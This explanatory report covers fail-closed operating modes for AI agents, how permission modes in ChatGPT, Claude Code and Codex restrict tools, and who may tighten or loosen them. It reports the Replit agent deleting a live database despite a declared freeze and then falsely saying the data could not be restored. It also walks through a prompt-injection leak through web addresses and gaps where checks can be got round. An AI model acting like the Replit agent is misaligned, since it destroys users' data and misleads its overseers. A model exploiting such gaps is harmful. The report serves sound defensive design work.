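# Fail-closed operating modes for AI agents: autonomous mode, safe mode and lockdown, and how changes between them are enforced

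## What are an agent's operating modes, and what does "fail closed" mean?

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it act through tools. Besides returning text as a chatbot does, an agent can change files, send messages, place orders or run programs. The people who run an agent rarely want it to have the same freedom at all times, so they define operating modes, which are named sets of permissions with rules on who may switch between them. Only one mode is in force at a time. In autonomous mode, the agent carries out permitted actions without asking a person each time. In safe mode, only a short list of low-risk actions runs freely, and everything else waits for a person or is refused. In lockdown, no new action with outside effects may start. A change of mode is fail-closed if a missing, late or broken check leaves the agent with less authority rather than more. The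 idea comes from computer security and is much older than AI agents. A closely related idea in safety engineering sometimes leads to the opposite advice.

### A coding agent and its harness

Suppose a software company runs a coding agent that can read a project's files, edit them, and deploy the new version to the servers that customers use. The model itself only takes in and produces text, so to edit a file it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives the details, such as the file, the line and the replacement text. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, passes the request to the tool and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes the next request. Fixing one bug may take dozens of these rounds, and a person may not check any of them.

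Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, compare the effects of prompt injection on a chatbot and on an agent. In this attack, an outsider plants text where a model will read it, such as in an email or on a web page, hoping that the model will treat it as an instruction. The attack may cause a chatbot to give a misleading answer, but it can cause an agent with tools to run unauthorised code, leak data or take an irreversible action.

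If the harness is built properly, the coding agent can affect the world only through dispatch, which is when the harness sends an approved action to the tool. Until then a deployment is only text, so stopping it leaves nothing to undo. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, puts runtime checks at this boundary because a check can still inspect the action before it has outside effects. The check can allow the action, deny it, delay it, change it or escalate it to a person. In Koch's example, a purchasing agent needs human approval for any purchase above 5,000 euros. A check like this, which must pass before an action starts or a mode changes, is called a gate.

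### Three modes, defined by what they allow

For the coding agent, the modes might look like this:

| Requested action | Autonomous mode | Safe mode | Lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | runs | runs | runs |
| Edit a project file | runs | waits for a person | refused |
| Deploy to customers | runs | waits for a person | refused |
| Delete the customer database | refused | refused | refused |

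In autonomous mode, an agent takes permitted actions without asking first, but the list of permitted actions can be short. The last row is included because people often take autonomous mode to mean "no limits".

The lockdown column depends on what counts as an outside effect, and a designer has to settle that case by case. A file in a throwaway copy of the project is inside. The same file in a folder that a build server watches is outside, because saving it starts a build. Reading a local file changes nothing, but fetching a web page sends a request to someone else's server, and the address in that request can carry data out. (Lockdown in this sense is also not the same thing as "Lockdown Mode", with capitals, which is the name of a product setting.)

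Defining a mode by its permissions is more practical than defining it by an attitude, because the harness can enforce a list of permitted tool calls and an auditor can read it. An instruction to "be careful" only gives the model more text, which it may or may not act on. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that run computer networks, also defines each level of autonomy by permissions. Each level has a set of tools for reading, a set for proposing changes and a set for executing them, plus gates of a certain strength. The gates must get stronger as the execute set grows, because the typical damage shifts from wasted time and bad advice to unsafe changes and late rollbacks. The paper presents this rule as qualitative, with no measurements to support it.

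Safe modes existed long before AI agents. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes one. The control's wording, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Safe Mode*, leaves blanks for the organisation to fill in the conditions that trigger safe mode and the restrictions that then apply. NIST has military operations, spaceflight, nuclear power plants and air traffic control in mind, and it allows both automatic and manual entry. Readers can therefore learn very little from the name "safe mode" alone about what a system will still do, so anyone using the name has to state the permissions too.

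### Tightening and loosening

The three modes form a small state machine, that is, a set of states with defined moves between them:

```
              tighten              tighten
AUTONOMOUS  ----------->   SAFE  ----------->   LOCKDOWN
            <-----------         <-----------
              loosen               loosen
```

An agent can also switch directly from autonomous mode to lockdown, which is the emergency stop. Switching directly from lockdown to autonomous mode is the riskiest transition, and a cautious designer may leave it out.

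To define "tighten" exactly, let $F(m)$ be the set of actions that run without anyone's approval in mode $m$, and $W(m)$ the set of actions that can run at all, with or without approval. A change from $m$ to $m'$ tightens authority if $F(m') \subseteq F(m)$ and $W(m') \subseteq W(m)$. Any change that adds a member to either set loosens authority. When the coding agent drops from autonomous to safe mode, deploying leaves $F$ but stays in $W$, because a person can still approve it. When the agent drops to lockdown, deploying leaves $W$ as well.

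The definition also covers changes between modes when neither is stricter than the other. Suppose the company adds a "release" mode, in which the agent may deploy but not edit, and an "authoring" mode, in which it may edit but not deploy. Moving from authoring to release counts as loosening, even though the agent loses the power to edit, because it gains the power to deploy. I think this is the right engineering choice, since the agent could do new damage with the power it gains.

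Each action has its own state, which is easy to confuse with the agent's mode. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a control layer between agents and their tools, in which an action is proposed, then evaluated, then permitted, deferred or denied. When an agent is in safe mode, a deployment that is waiting for a person is in the deferred state. The mode belongs to the agent and must be one of the inputs to the evaluation.

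### Fail closed, fail open

A gate can approve a request, refuse it, or fail to give a usable answer because the checking program has crashed, the network is down, or the reply arrives too late or makes no sense. If there is no usable answer, the gate fails closed if the action or mode change is then refused, and fails open if it goes ahead. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a strict fail-closed design for checking tool calls inside an operating system's core. A language model scores each call, and if that model is not loaded, runs out of working memory or hangs, the gateway denies every tool call on the system until the model recovers.

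"Refuse when in doubt" is a sufficient rule for actions, but not for mode changes. Suppose the coding agent is in safe mode, someone asks for autonomous mode, and the service that verifies such requests is down. Refusing keeps the agent in safe mode, as it should. But if the agent is in autonomous mode and someone orders a lockdown while the service is down, refusing leaves the agent free to deploy. For mode changes, failing closed has to mean that a failed check doesn't leave the agent with more authority than the person giving the order intended. A designer can achieve this by not making changes to a more restrictive mode depend on fragile checks, or by giving autonomous mode an expiry time so that it ends unless someone renews it.

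### Why "fail-safe" is a bad name for this

An electric door lock that loses power is in the same position as a harness whose checker has crashed, and the building trade has a term for each way the lock can behave. Greene's *Fail safe vs. fail secure* defines the terms by what the power is for. A fail-safe lock needs power to stay locked, so it unlocks in a power cut. A fail-secure lock needs power to unlock, so it stays locked. Stairwell doors that must let people back onto a floor have fail-safe locks. When the fire alarm goes off, the lock loses power, and people on the stairs can go back onto the floor to look for another exit. A fail-safe lock on a building's entrance would let anyone in whenever the electricity failed, and Greene points out that this can be dangerous for the occupants too.

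So protecting property and protecting life can require a lock to fail in opposite ways. In practice, the two goals conflict less often than the names suggest, because both terms describe only the side of the door with the key, and most locks of either kind always let people out. This is a decent model for the mode changes above. Tightening is like going out, which should always work, and loosening is like coming in from the side with the key.

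Computer security inherited the muddle. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, gives "fail-safe" two meanings. One is a synonym for "fail-secure": the system stops in a way that keeps it secure, though the failure might still damage something. The other is a stop that prevents damage to data, property or life, though the failure might still compromise security. Shirey calls these "opposing design alternatives" and tells authors of internet standards not to use the term without defining it. (The glossary has a third term, "fail-soft", for shutting down only the affected, non-essential functions. Safe mode is close to that.)

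Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, explains how security people came to treat refusal as safe. If a system's purpose is to let people use information, a refused request leaves the user with the information they had before, so no harm follows. This argument fails when software controls physical things. In the Finnish town of Lappeenranta, an attack cut a heating system off from its network connection. The heaters kept rebooting to try to reconnect, and the heating eventually went off in freezing weather. "Fail closed" is the better term because it means only that the action does not happen, whether or not that is safe.

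### Default deny is something else

Under default deny, a working checker refuses any action that no rule permits. A system fails closed if it refuses actions when the checker itself is not working. A system can easily have default deny without failing closed.

Suppose the coding agent's harness checks with a policy service before each tool call, and the service has a list of permitted actions. Deploying is not on the list, so the service refuses every deployment the model requests, and the system passes any ordinary test. But after complaints that the service was slow, a programmer set the harness to proceed if it got no reply within two seconds. One night the model requests a deployment while the service is restarting. After two seconds without a reply, the harness releases the new version to customers, even though the list correctly omits deploying.

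*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, warns that a controller should not execute the model's raw action just because the program that authorises actions has crashed. It proposes making that program a mandatory part of the route to the motors, so that the robot cannot move without it.

NIST treats the two properties as separate controls and does not require both for every system. It sorts systems by the harm a breach could do and gives each class a baseline of controls. myctrl.tools' *Deny By Default — Allow By Exception* describes the control that refuses network traffic unless someone has approved it, and lists it for moderate-impact and high-impact systems. myctrl.tools' *Fail Secure* describes the control for what happens when the firewall or other boundary device fails, and lists it for high-impact systems only. The owner of a moderate-impact system can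 therefore satisfy this part of the baseline with a firewall that refuses all unapproved traffic while it is working, even if it lets traffic through when it fails, though many such firewalls may fail secure anyway.

Conversely, a checker that works from a list of forbidden actions may fail closed by refusing everything when it crashes, yet allow a newly installed tool because nobody has thought to forbid it. Neither property helps when the checker is running but gives the wrong answer. *Governed MCP* states that its fail-closed guarantee covers only an unavailable scoring model, and it leaves well-formed but mistaken scores to other defences, including a calibration test at start-up.

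### The two principles of 1975

Both ideas have roots in the eight design principles listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975. Saltzer had listed five principles the year before, based on his work on the security of Multics, an early computer system with many simultaneous users. Two of the eight principles matter most for operating modes.

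The first is fail-safe defaults, which they credit to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. The rule reads "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion" on the original page, which Levchenko (2017) reprints in *Principles* for a computer security course. The argument for it is that a bug in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block something that should be allowed, so somebody complains and the bug gets fixed, while a bug in a mechanism that excludes tends to allow something that should be blocked, which normal use may never reveal. For example, an engineer will be looking into a coding agent within minutes if it can't deploy on release day, but may not notice for a year that it can deploy when it shouldn't.

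Read strictly, this principle means default deny, where access is refused unless someone has granted it. But Saltzer and Schroeder add that it applies to a mechanism's underlying implementation as well as its outward appearance, and their reasoning about mistakes extends fairly naturally to outages. Later authors narrowed the principle. Smith (2012), in a review of the principles, called the "deny by default" used in his own textbook a more specific variant and noted that the original wording also fits safety and control systems. NIST now states the part about failure as a separate principle of secure failure. As worded on myctrl.tools, components "fail in a state that denies rather than grants access".

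The second principle is complete mediation: every access to every object must be checked for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder extend it beyond normal operation to initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, so the mode an agent starts in after a crash is a security decision. A harness that restarts in autonomous mode because its configuration file sets that mode has loosened authority without a gate. Saltzer and Schroeder are also suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the results of earlier checks. If authority changes, they write, someone must systematically update those results. Smith gives the example of a program that keeps a file open after the owner withdraws permission, and he thinks the risk is worst in distributed, long-running processes. An agent working on an overnight task is a long-running process. If its harness checked "may deploy" at nine in the evening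 and stored the answer, a lockdown at ten won't block deployment until that answer is cleared. *Faramesh* handles one version of the problem by re-evaluating a deferred action when the approval arrives, under the policy then in force.

Smith himself doubted that complete mediation had survived, because modern networks spread their decisions over firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products, and no single point has enough information for a correct decision. This objection is weaker for an agent whose every tool call goes through one harness, since the harness is that single point. It still applies fully if the agent can open a command line and reach the network while bypassing the harness.

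## Which modes do current agent products offer, and what does each switch off?

The modes in current products only partly match the categories of autonomous mode, safe mode and lockdown. OpenAI gives ChatGPT a setting called Lockdown Mode, which blocks ways that data can leave a conversation but leaves much else unchanged. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has six permission modes. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has one setting for what its commands can access and another for when it must ask for approval.

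### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT's enterprise, education, healthcare and teachers' plans on 13 February 2026 (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). On 4 June it began extending the setting to personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves. At launch, OpenAI intended the setting for people such as executives and security teams. It is optional, and OpenAI said that most users don't need it.

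OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help article for the setting, lists the following restrictions:

- Web browsing uses only cached pages, so results may be old or missing.
- ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary responses or fetch them from the web. Users can still upload images and generate new ones.
- Deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources, is off. So is agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites.
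- Users cannot let code from Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, reach the network.
- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, but it can work on files that the user uploads.
- On personal and self-serve Business accounts, ChatGPT blocks live access to external services, and writing through connected apps, where these conflict with the setting's protections.

Memory, file uploads, conversation sharing and the use of conversations for training stay as they were.

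Most of these restrictions concern outgoing requests. Suppose a user pastes a confidential contract into a chat and asks ChatGPT to compare it with advice on a website. An attacker has hidden a line on that site telling the model to open a web address that contains the contract's text. If the model does this, the attacker's server receives the text as part of the request. OpenAI describes prompt injection as "a challenging research problem" and doesn't claim that it can keep the hidden line out. But it can block the request, which has to pass through its own software. With cached browsing, ChatGPT reads a copy of the page that OpenAI already holds, and no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Fetching an image also sends a request, so the image restriction blocks a similar leak.

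OpenAI calls this way of disabling tools "deterministic". The software withholds the tool no matter what an attacker has persuaded the model to attempt. A filter that looks for malicious text can't provide this assurance, because it will miss some attacks and an attacker can try many wordings. Lockdown Mode doesn't stop the hidden line from affecting the answer, so ChatGPT might still describe a harmful clause as standard. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that the mode prevents all data leaks, because connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques all leave some risk.

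Lockdown Mode also has gaps by design. It doesn't affect Codex's network access, so if a developer has given Codex internet access, the agent can still send requests out. In managed workspaces, where an administrator controls the members' accounts, it doesn't automatically disable every app. The administrator decides which apps and actions remain, and OpenAI advises them to consider who could see the result of an action. Reading from a trusted app gives an attacker little chance to receive data, though it may bring sensitive data into the conversation. Writing is riskier, and OpenAI recommends against it unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker can't see the effect. Commenting on a public bug tracker fails that test, while adding a note to a small team's private folder is easier to defend.

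Eligible users can also turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat by selecting its label in the message box. OpenAI gives these steps under personal and self-serve Business accounts, and doesn't say whether members of managed workspaces can do this too. Partway through a chat looks like the worst time to turn it off, because a malicious instruction from a file uploaded earlier may still be in the conversation when live requests become possible again. The help article doesn't cover this case.

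In a managed workspace, the administrator creates a role, designates it as a Lockdown Mode role, and assigns people or groups to it. If a member also holds another role that grants a capability the Lockdown Mode role restricts, the restriction takes precedence. To restore the capability, a workspace owner has to remove the member or group from the Lockdown Mode role. This is a sensible way to combine roles, because otherwise an executive could lose the protection by joining a project team whose role allows agent mode.

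Turning on Lockdown Mode tightens authority as defined earlier, because it removes actions and adds none. It still isn't lockdown in this report's sense, because a company can let its members keep using an app that writes to shared files while the setting is on.

### Claude Code's permission modes

Claude Code runs Anthropic's model Claude on a developer's files and command line. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* defines its six modes by what runs without a prompt to the user:

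- Manual mode runs reads. It asks before most file edits, shell commands and network requests.
- `acceptEdits` also runs file edits and common file commands, including deletion, inside the working directory. Other commands still prompt.
- `plan` lets Claude read files and explore, and normally refuses edits to the source until the user approves a written plan.
- `auto` runs actions without routine prompts, but a second model, the classifier, reviews the riskier ones and can refuse them.
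- `dontAsk` runs what Manual mode would run unprompted, plus whatever the user has approved in advance. It refuses anything that would otherwise cause a prompt.
- `bypassPermissions` runs nearly everything immediately, with no classifier. Anthropic says to use it only in isolated containers and virtual machines.

Users and administrators can add rules to any mode. A deny rule, which forbids a tool or command, applies even in `bypassPermissions`. By default, no Claude Code mode automatically approves a command that would delete a critical directory, such as the user's home folder. In the latest versions, users can change a setting to turn off the prompt for these commands in `bypassPermissions`.

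According to the newer copy of Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, unless the user or organisation has chosen another mode. Anthropic's engineers say they want an alternative to manual prompts because users accept 93% of them. That figure doesn't show how many of the accepted actions were harmful, but users who accept so many prompts may well have stopped reading them.

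In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then allows most reads and edits in the working directory and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. The coding agent from the earlier example could therefore edit a project file immediately, but its request to deploy would go to the classifier. By default, the classifier blocks production deployments, running downloaded code, and force pushes that overwrite shared history, among other actions. A user can lift many of these blocks by naming both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" is too vague, but naming the branch as well may be enough.

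Claude Code removes tool results from the requests it sends to the classifier, so hostile text on a web page can mislead Claude but can't reach the classifier directly. The classifier sees the user's messages and treats "don't push" as a reason to block pushes. However, Claude Code may drop that message when it shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a hard guarantee.

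Anthropic's documentation says that a missing verdict leads to a refusal when Claude Code can't parse the classifier's response, or when Anthropic's server reviews the session but a check times out or returns a damaged result. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, Claude Code can stop the turn (the work that follows a user's message). If the server doesn't review the session at all, Claude Code sends requests to its own classifier instead. If auto mode is unavailable at the start of a session, the session begins in Manual mode.

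After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. In an unattended run with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working.

Claude Code's documentation describes two cases in which a mode is less restrictive than it may appear. In an interactive terminal session where the user has made `bypassPermissions` available, Claude Code doesn't enforce the blocks of `plan` mode. It still instructs Claude not to edit, but if Claude attempts an edit anyway, the edit runs without a prompt. The second case arises when a developer has a rule that approves every shell command. Claude Code suspends this rule in auto mode so that the classifier can review the commands, and restores it when the developer leaves. After a switch from auto to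 Manual, most shell commands therefore run with neither a classifier nor a prompt.

### Codex's sandbox and approval settings

Codex has separate settings for what a command can reach and when Codex must ask before acting, which Claude Code's modes partly combine. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls the first setting the sandbox mode and the second the approval policy. On a user's own computer, the operating system enforces the sandbox. This matters for the command-line problem raised by complete mediation, because a harness may approve a harmless-looking script without knowing what other programs it will start. The network rules also apply to those programs.

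In Codex's `read-only` mode, commands can read files but not change them. In `workspace-write`, they can also write in the current project and in temporary folders, but certain folders inside the project stay read-only. One of these holds Codex's own configuration, and protecting it makes it harder for the agent to change its limits. Both modes block network access by default. `danger-full-access` removes the sandbox.

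With the `on-request` approval policy, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks for approval when it needs to go outside. With `never`, it doesn't ask. OpenAI's page also describes an `untrusted` policy, under which only known-safe reads run automatically. However, *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that version 0.149.0 removed this policy.

How much freedom Codex has under `never` depends on the setting paired with it. With `read-only`, the agent can only read files and cannot request more access. With `danger-full-access`, it has what OpenAI calls full access, so its commands can edit any file and use the network without approval. The usual preset is `workspace-write` with `on-request`.

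Codex's web search is a separate tool that uses a cache by default, much like browsing in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. Under full access, it switches to live results. Users can also give commands network access and limit it to a list of destinations. If Codex can't look up a listed address, or the lookup times out, it blocks the connection.

OpenAI added an automatic reviewer, Auto-review, to Codex in April 2026. Until then, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, users had to either approve actions frequently or turn on full access and give up oversight. With Auto-review, another Codex agent decides whether to approve requests to cross the sandbox boundary. Work inside the sandbox continues without review, and Auto-review doesn't widen the sandbox.

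According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer receives relevant tool outputs as well as the user's messages and the proposed action. It can therefore check whether a command fits what the agent has found, which Anthropic's classifier often can't do. But text planted by an attacker may also reach the reviewer. Neither company's documentation shows which design makes fewer mistakes.

Codex doesn't run the action if it cannot build the review request, if the review session fails, or if the reviewer's answer makes no sense. It also doesn't run the action if the review times out, but it tells the main agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. After an explicit denial, Codex tells the agent to find a safer approach or ask the user, and not to use a workaround to get the same result. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the retry goes back to the reviewer,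 which may deny it again.

Codex aborts the turn after three consecutive denials, or after ten denials in the last 50 reviews. This is firmer than Claude Code's response in an unattended run, but the two products' limits catch different patterns. For example, an agent that is denied on every sixth review never gets three denials in a row and gets at most nine in any 50 reviews, so Codex never aborts. Claude Code's running total would reach 20 after 120 reviews.

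Administrators can restrict which modes users can choose. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a beta system in which named profiles replace the older sandbox settings. Once an administrator lists the allowed profiles, Codex denies all others by default, including any that OpenAI adds in future versions. Under the older system, OpenAI allows its own staff to run Codex only in `read-only` or `workspace-write` mode, so none of them can select full access.

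### The products side by side

The table compares Lockdown Mode with two configurations of each coding agent, one with an automatic reviewer and one that never asks for approval. "Not documented" means the maker's page on the mode doesn't cover the point.

| | ChatGPT, Lockdown Mode | Claude Code, `auto` | Claude Code, `dontAsk` | Codex, `workspace-write` with Auto-review | Codex, `read-only` with `never` |
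|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Uploaded files and cached pages; some apps in managed workspaces | Runs; the first read outside the working directory may prompt | Runs in the working directory; elsewhere needs advance approval | Runs | Runs |
| Writing | Blocks conflicting app writes on personal accounts; administrators choose in managed workspaces | Runs in the working directory, except on protected files; classifier reviews most other writes | Needs advance approval | Runs in the workspace; reviewer decides elsewhere | Refuses |
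| Network access | No live browsing; permitted apps may still connect | Classifier reviews most requests | Needs advance approval | Off by default; reviewer decides on exceptions | Off for commands |
| Need for approval | Users cannot approve Canvas networking; app approvals not documented | Classifier replaces most prompts; some rules still require a person | Never asks; refuses instead | Reviewer replaces most prompts | Never asks |
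| Who can switch the mode | Account holder; administrator in managed workspaces | User; administrator can remove the mode | User, with a startup flag or settings | User, within the administrator's limits | User, within the administrator's limits |
| If a check is unavailable | Not documented | Refuses the action, or starts in Manual if the mode is unavailable | No automatic reviewer; failure of the rule check not documented | Refuses the action | No automatic reviewer |

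Lockdown Mode is deterministic once ChatGPT detects that it is on. The "not documented" entry in the ChatGPT column refers to what happens if ChatGPT can't load the account's setting or the member's role, which OpenAI's help article doesn't cover. A fail-closed design would apply the restrictions until that information loaded, but the documentation doesn't show whether OpenAI chose that design.

The row on switching shows how much these products rely on the user. In Claude Code, the user presses Shift+Tab to move between modes, and switching to auto mode needs no confirmation. If the user has enabled both `bypassPermissions` and `auto`, Shift+Tab reaches `bypassPermissions` first. Asking Claude in the chat to change the mode doesn't work, which at least keeps the switch out of the model's control. OpenAI's desktop app always offers its ask-for-approval mode, but the user must enable the looser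 modes in the settings first, according to *权限*, the Chinese version of OpenAI's permissions page. Who may loosen a mode, and whether that should include the person it restricts, is a wider question.

### Settings chosen in advance

Nearly all of these modes are designed for people who know beforehand how much freedom the work needs. For example, an executive might turn on Lockdown Mode before discussing an acquisition, or a developer might start an overnight test run in `dontAsk`. With nothing approved in advance, `dontAsk` is close to the safe mode described earlier, except that no person is involved. But a developer can't switch to it with the keyboard shortcut, so it isn't much use when they see a running agent go wrong.

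The limits on repeated denials do react to events, but each applies to only one agent and depends on the reviewer detecting that something is wrong. If an attacker steals a credential and uses it for actions that look routine, the reviewer may approve them all, and the limit will never trip.

If an administrator disables auto mode in Claude Code, a session already running in it leaves the mode when the new setting arrives. Before version 2.1.251, the session stayed in auto mode until it ended. After leaving auto mode, the agent can still keep working and asking for approval. Anthropic's page on modes doesn't specify how long the setting takes to arrive.

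A company that discovers a stolen credential while 200 agents are running needs to be able to restrict those agents before their next session. That requires a trigger, which may be an alarm or a person with the authority to give the order, and a channel that carries the order to every harness, including those in the middle of a task. OpenAI's Control Room, from November 2026, is aimed at this problem.

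## Who may change an agent's mode, and where must the rule be enforced?

The company with 200 running agents and a stolen credential has to decide beforehand who can order the agents into lockdown and who can release them. A company usually shouldn't give both powers to the same people, even though that would be simplest, because wrongly releasing the agents can lead to the loss of the customer database, while wrongly locking them down mostly wastes time.

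### Many may tighten, few may loosen

Under the asymmetric rule, many parties may tighten an agent's mode, but only a named authority outside the agent may loosen it. The company might apply the rule to its coding agents like this:

| Party | May tighten | May loosen |
|---|---|---|
| Developer using an agent | Their own agents | Their own agents, but never out of a company lockdown |
| On-call engineers | All agents | No |
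| Monitor (software that looks for suspicious actions) | The agents it watches | No |
| The agent | Itself | No, but it can ask |
| Head of security | All agents | All agents |

Who may lift a restriction can depend on who imposed it and why. It makes sense to let developers lift restrictions they put on their own sessions, and Claude Code and Codex mostly work this way. But if the company orders a lockdown because a credential was stolen, the developer shouldn't be able to lift it, since the thief may be using the developer's account.

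More parties should be able to tighten an agent's mode than to loosen it, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose four parties can order a lockdown, and each misses a given problem 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, all four miss it with probability $0.3^4$, or about 0.8%. Now suppose the same four can also end a lockdown, and an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over each of them independently. The chance of taking over at least one is $1 - 0.98^4$, or about 7.8%, compared with 2% if only one party could end the lockdown. These figures are invented, and real misses are rarely independent, because an engineer and a monitor may rely on the same log. Still, each added party makes a missed emergency less likely if it can tighten the mode, and a wrongful release more likely if it can loosen it.

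Allowing more parties to tighten modes also means more false alarms, and an attacker who takes over a monitor can use it to stop the company's work. A designer can limit the damage by restricting which modes each party can tighten, which is why the agent in the table can tighten only its own.

Letting an agent tighten its own mode is useful, for example when it finds text in a file that looks like a planted instruction. But the agent shouldn't be able to loosen its mode, because prompt injection works by corrupting its judgement. Claude Code's auto mode applies the same principle to limits that a user states in the chat. According to Anthropic, if the user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the limit holds until the user lifts it, even if Claude concludes that the review has happened.

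Claude Code's settings follow the asymmetric rule fairly closely. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, an administrator, a project or a user can disable `bypassPermissions`. A company that builds Claude Code into its own product can supply further policy that tightens the administrator's policy but can't loosen it. A user who controls a session from a phone can't select auto mode or `bypassPermissions`, but can switch from Manual to accepting edits automatically. Other vendors may set different limits.

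### When one permission covers both directions

Suppose the company's control service has a single command, `set_mode`, and anyone who may call it can choose any mode. If only the head of security has this permission, an engineer who sees an agent deleting files at night has to wake the head of security to stop it. If the engineers, the monitor and the agents have it too, an attacker who steals the monitor's key can end a lockdown. An agent that can put itself in safe mode can also put itself in autonomous mode, and an attacker may plant an instruction to do so.

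Splitting the command into `tighten` and `loosen` helps, but the service must also check whether each request would tighten or loosen the current mode. Suppose the monitor requests safe mode, the head of security orders lockdown a second later, and a network delay makes the monitor's request arrive last. A service that applies each request as it arrives will move the agent from lockdown to safe mode, so a request meant to tighten the mode will loosen it.

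The service can avoid this by keeping each party's restriction separately. Let $F_i$ be the actions that restriction $i$ allows without approval, and $W_i$ the actions it allows at all. The agent's permissions are then the actions that every restriction allows:

$$F = \bigcap_i F_i, \qquad W = \bigcap_i W_i$$

Adding a restriction can only shrink these sets, so the order messages arrive in doesn't matter. Loosening now means removing a restriction or making it allow more, and the service can let only the authority do that.

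A person allowed to loosen an agent's mode can also do so almost by accident. In Manual mode, Claude Code's approval prompt for a shell command may include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". One keypress then approves the command and changes the rules for everything after it. Anthropic omits this option when one of the user's own rules requires the prompt, because the prompt would still appear in auto mode. Since users accept nearly all prompts, a separate confirmation for changing modes would be safer.

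### The Replit incident

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing it. He was building an app for SaaStr, a community he founded for people in the software business. The agent deleted the app's live database even though he had declared a "code and action freeze", according to Fortune (2025), which drew on his social media posts. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page dates the incident to 18 July.

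The freeze consisted of messages to the agent. Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without explicit permission and gave eleven warnings in capital letters, according to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*. He had also assumed that the development version of the app had its own database, but it shared one with the live app. After some queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands, and the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies disappeared.

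By the definitions used here, Lemkin's agent never changed mode. The platform would carry out the same tool calls after he declared the freeze as before, so $F$ and $W$ stayed the same. The freeze had no gate that could fail open or closed. SaaStr, writing from the user's side, also concluded that Replit's design gave users no way to enforce a freeze.

Parts of the story rest on the agent's own account, which deserves little trust. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the agent as writing that it had "panicked", but a model that has to explain a failure will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, and he then restored it himself. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and wrote that this "should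 never be possible".

Masad announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a mode for planning without touching the code. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the separation applied to all new apps. Existing apps took longer to separate. Replit did not shut down the old databases that several apps shared until 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the incident. It still tells users how to recognise an app whose development and production versions share a database.

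Replit's *Development and production databases* describes the current system, in which the agent can change the development database but can access production data only through a read-only copy. Changes the agent makes to the development database's structure, such as removing a column, reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy, and waits for the user's approval. The user can still approve a mistake. For example, if the agent has renamed a table and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, publishing drops the data.

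The separation protects databases that Replit manages. If a user has stored a password for an outside database in the project, Replit doesn't describe any similar limit on what the agent can do with it. The separation also doesn't freeze code. For that, Replit now has Plan mode, in which the agent doesn't modify code or data until the user selects "Start building". Replit's *Plan Mode* doesn't explain what enforces this. When Masad announced the mode, SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

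A mode called "plan mode" does not necessarily prevent an agent from making changes. Posit, which makes data analysis software, has an assistant with a plan mode. According to Posit's *Plan Mode*, the assistant can still edit files and run code in this mode, but is instructed to avoid doing so unless necessary. Lemkin's freeze also relied on instructions that the agent was able to violate.

### Where to put the check

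Replit moved the protection of production data out of the conversation and into the database connection. A mode can also take effect in the harness, or in a gateway, which is a separate service that tool calls pass through on their way to the tools. These places differ in what they can see and stop:

| Place | What it can see | What it can stop | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The conversation | Nothing; it only makes some actions less likely | The agent keeps all its authority |
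| Harness | Each tool call and its details, and usually the conversation | Calls that pass through it | A full crash stops new calls; a crash of the check alone may not |
| Gateway | Tool calls from every connected agent | Calls that have no other route to the tool | Calls stop, unless the harness can go around it |
| Operating system or credentials | Programs, files, network addresses and accounts, but not the purpose of an action | Any program inside the sandbox, or any request from a restricted account | Depends on the part: a database that is down refuses everyone, but a key already issued may keep working |

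*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) explains that a prompt instruction makes an agent less likely to follow a harmful path, meaning a sequence of steps through a task, but cannot block a harmful step if the model requests it anyway.

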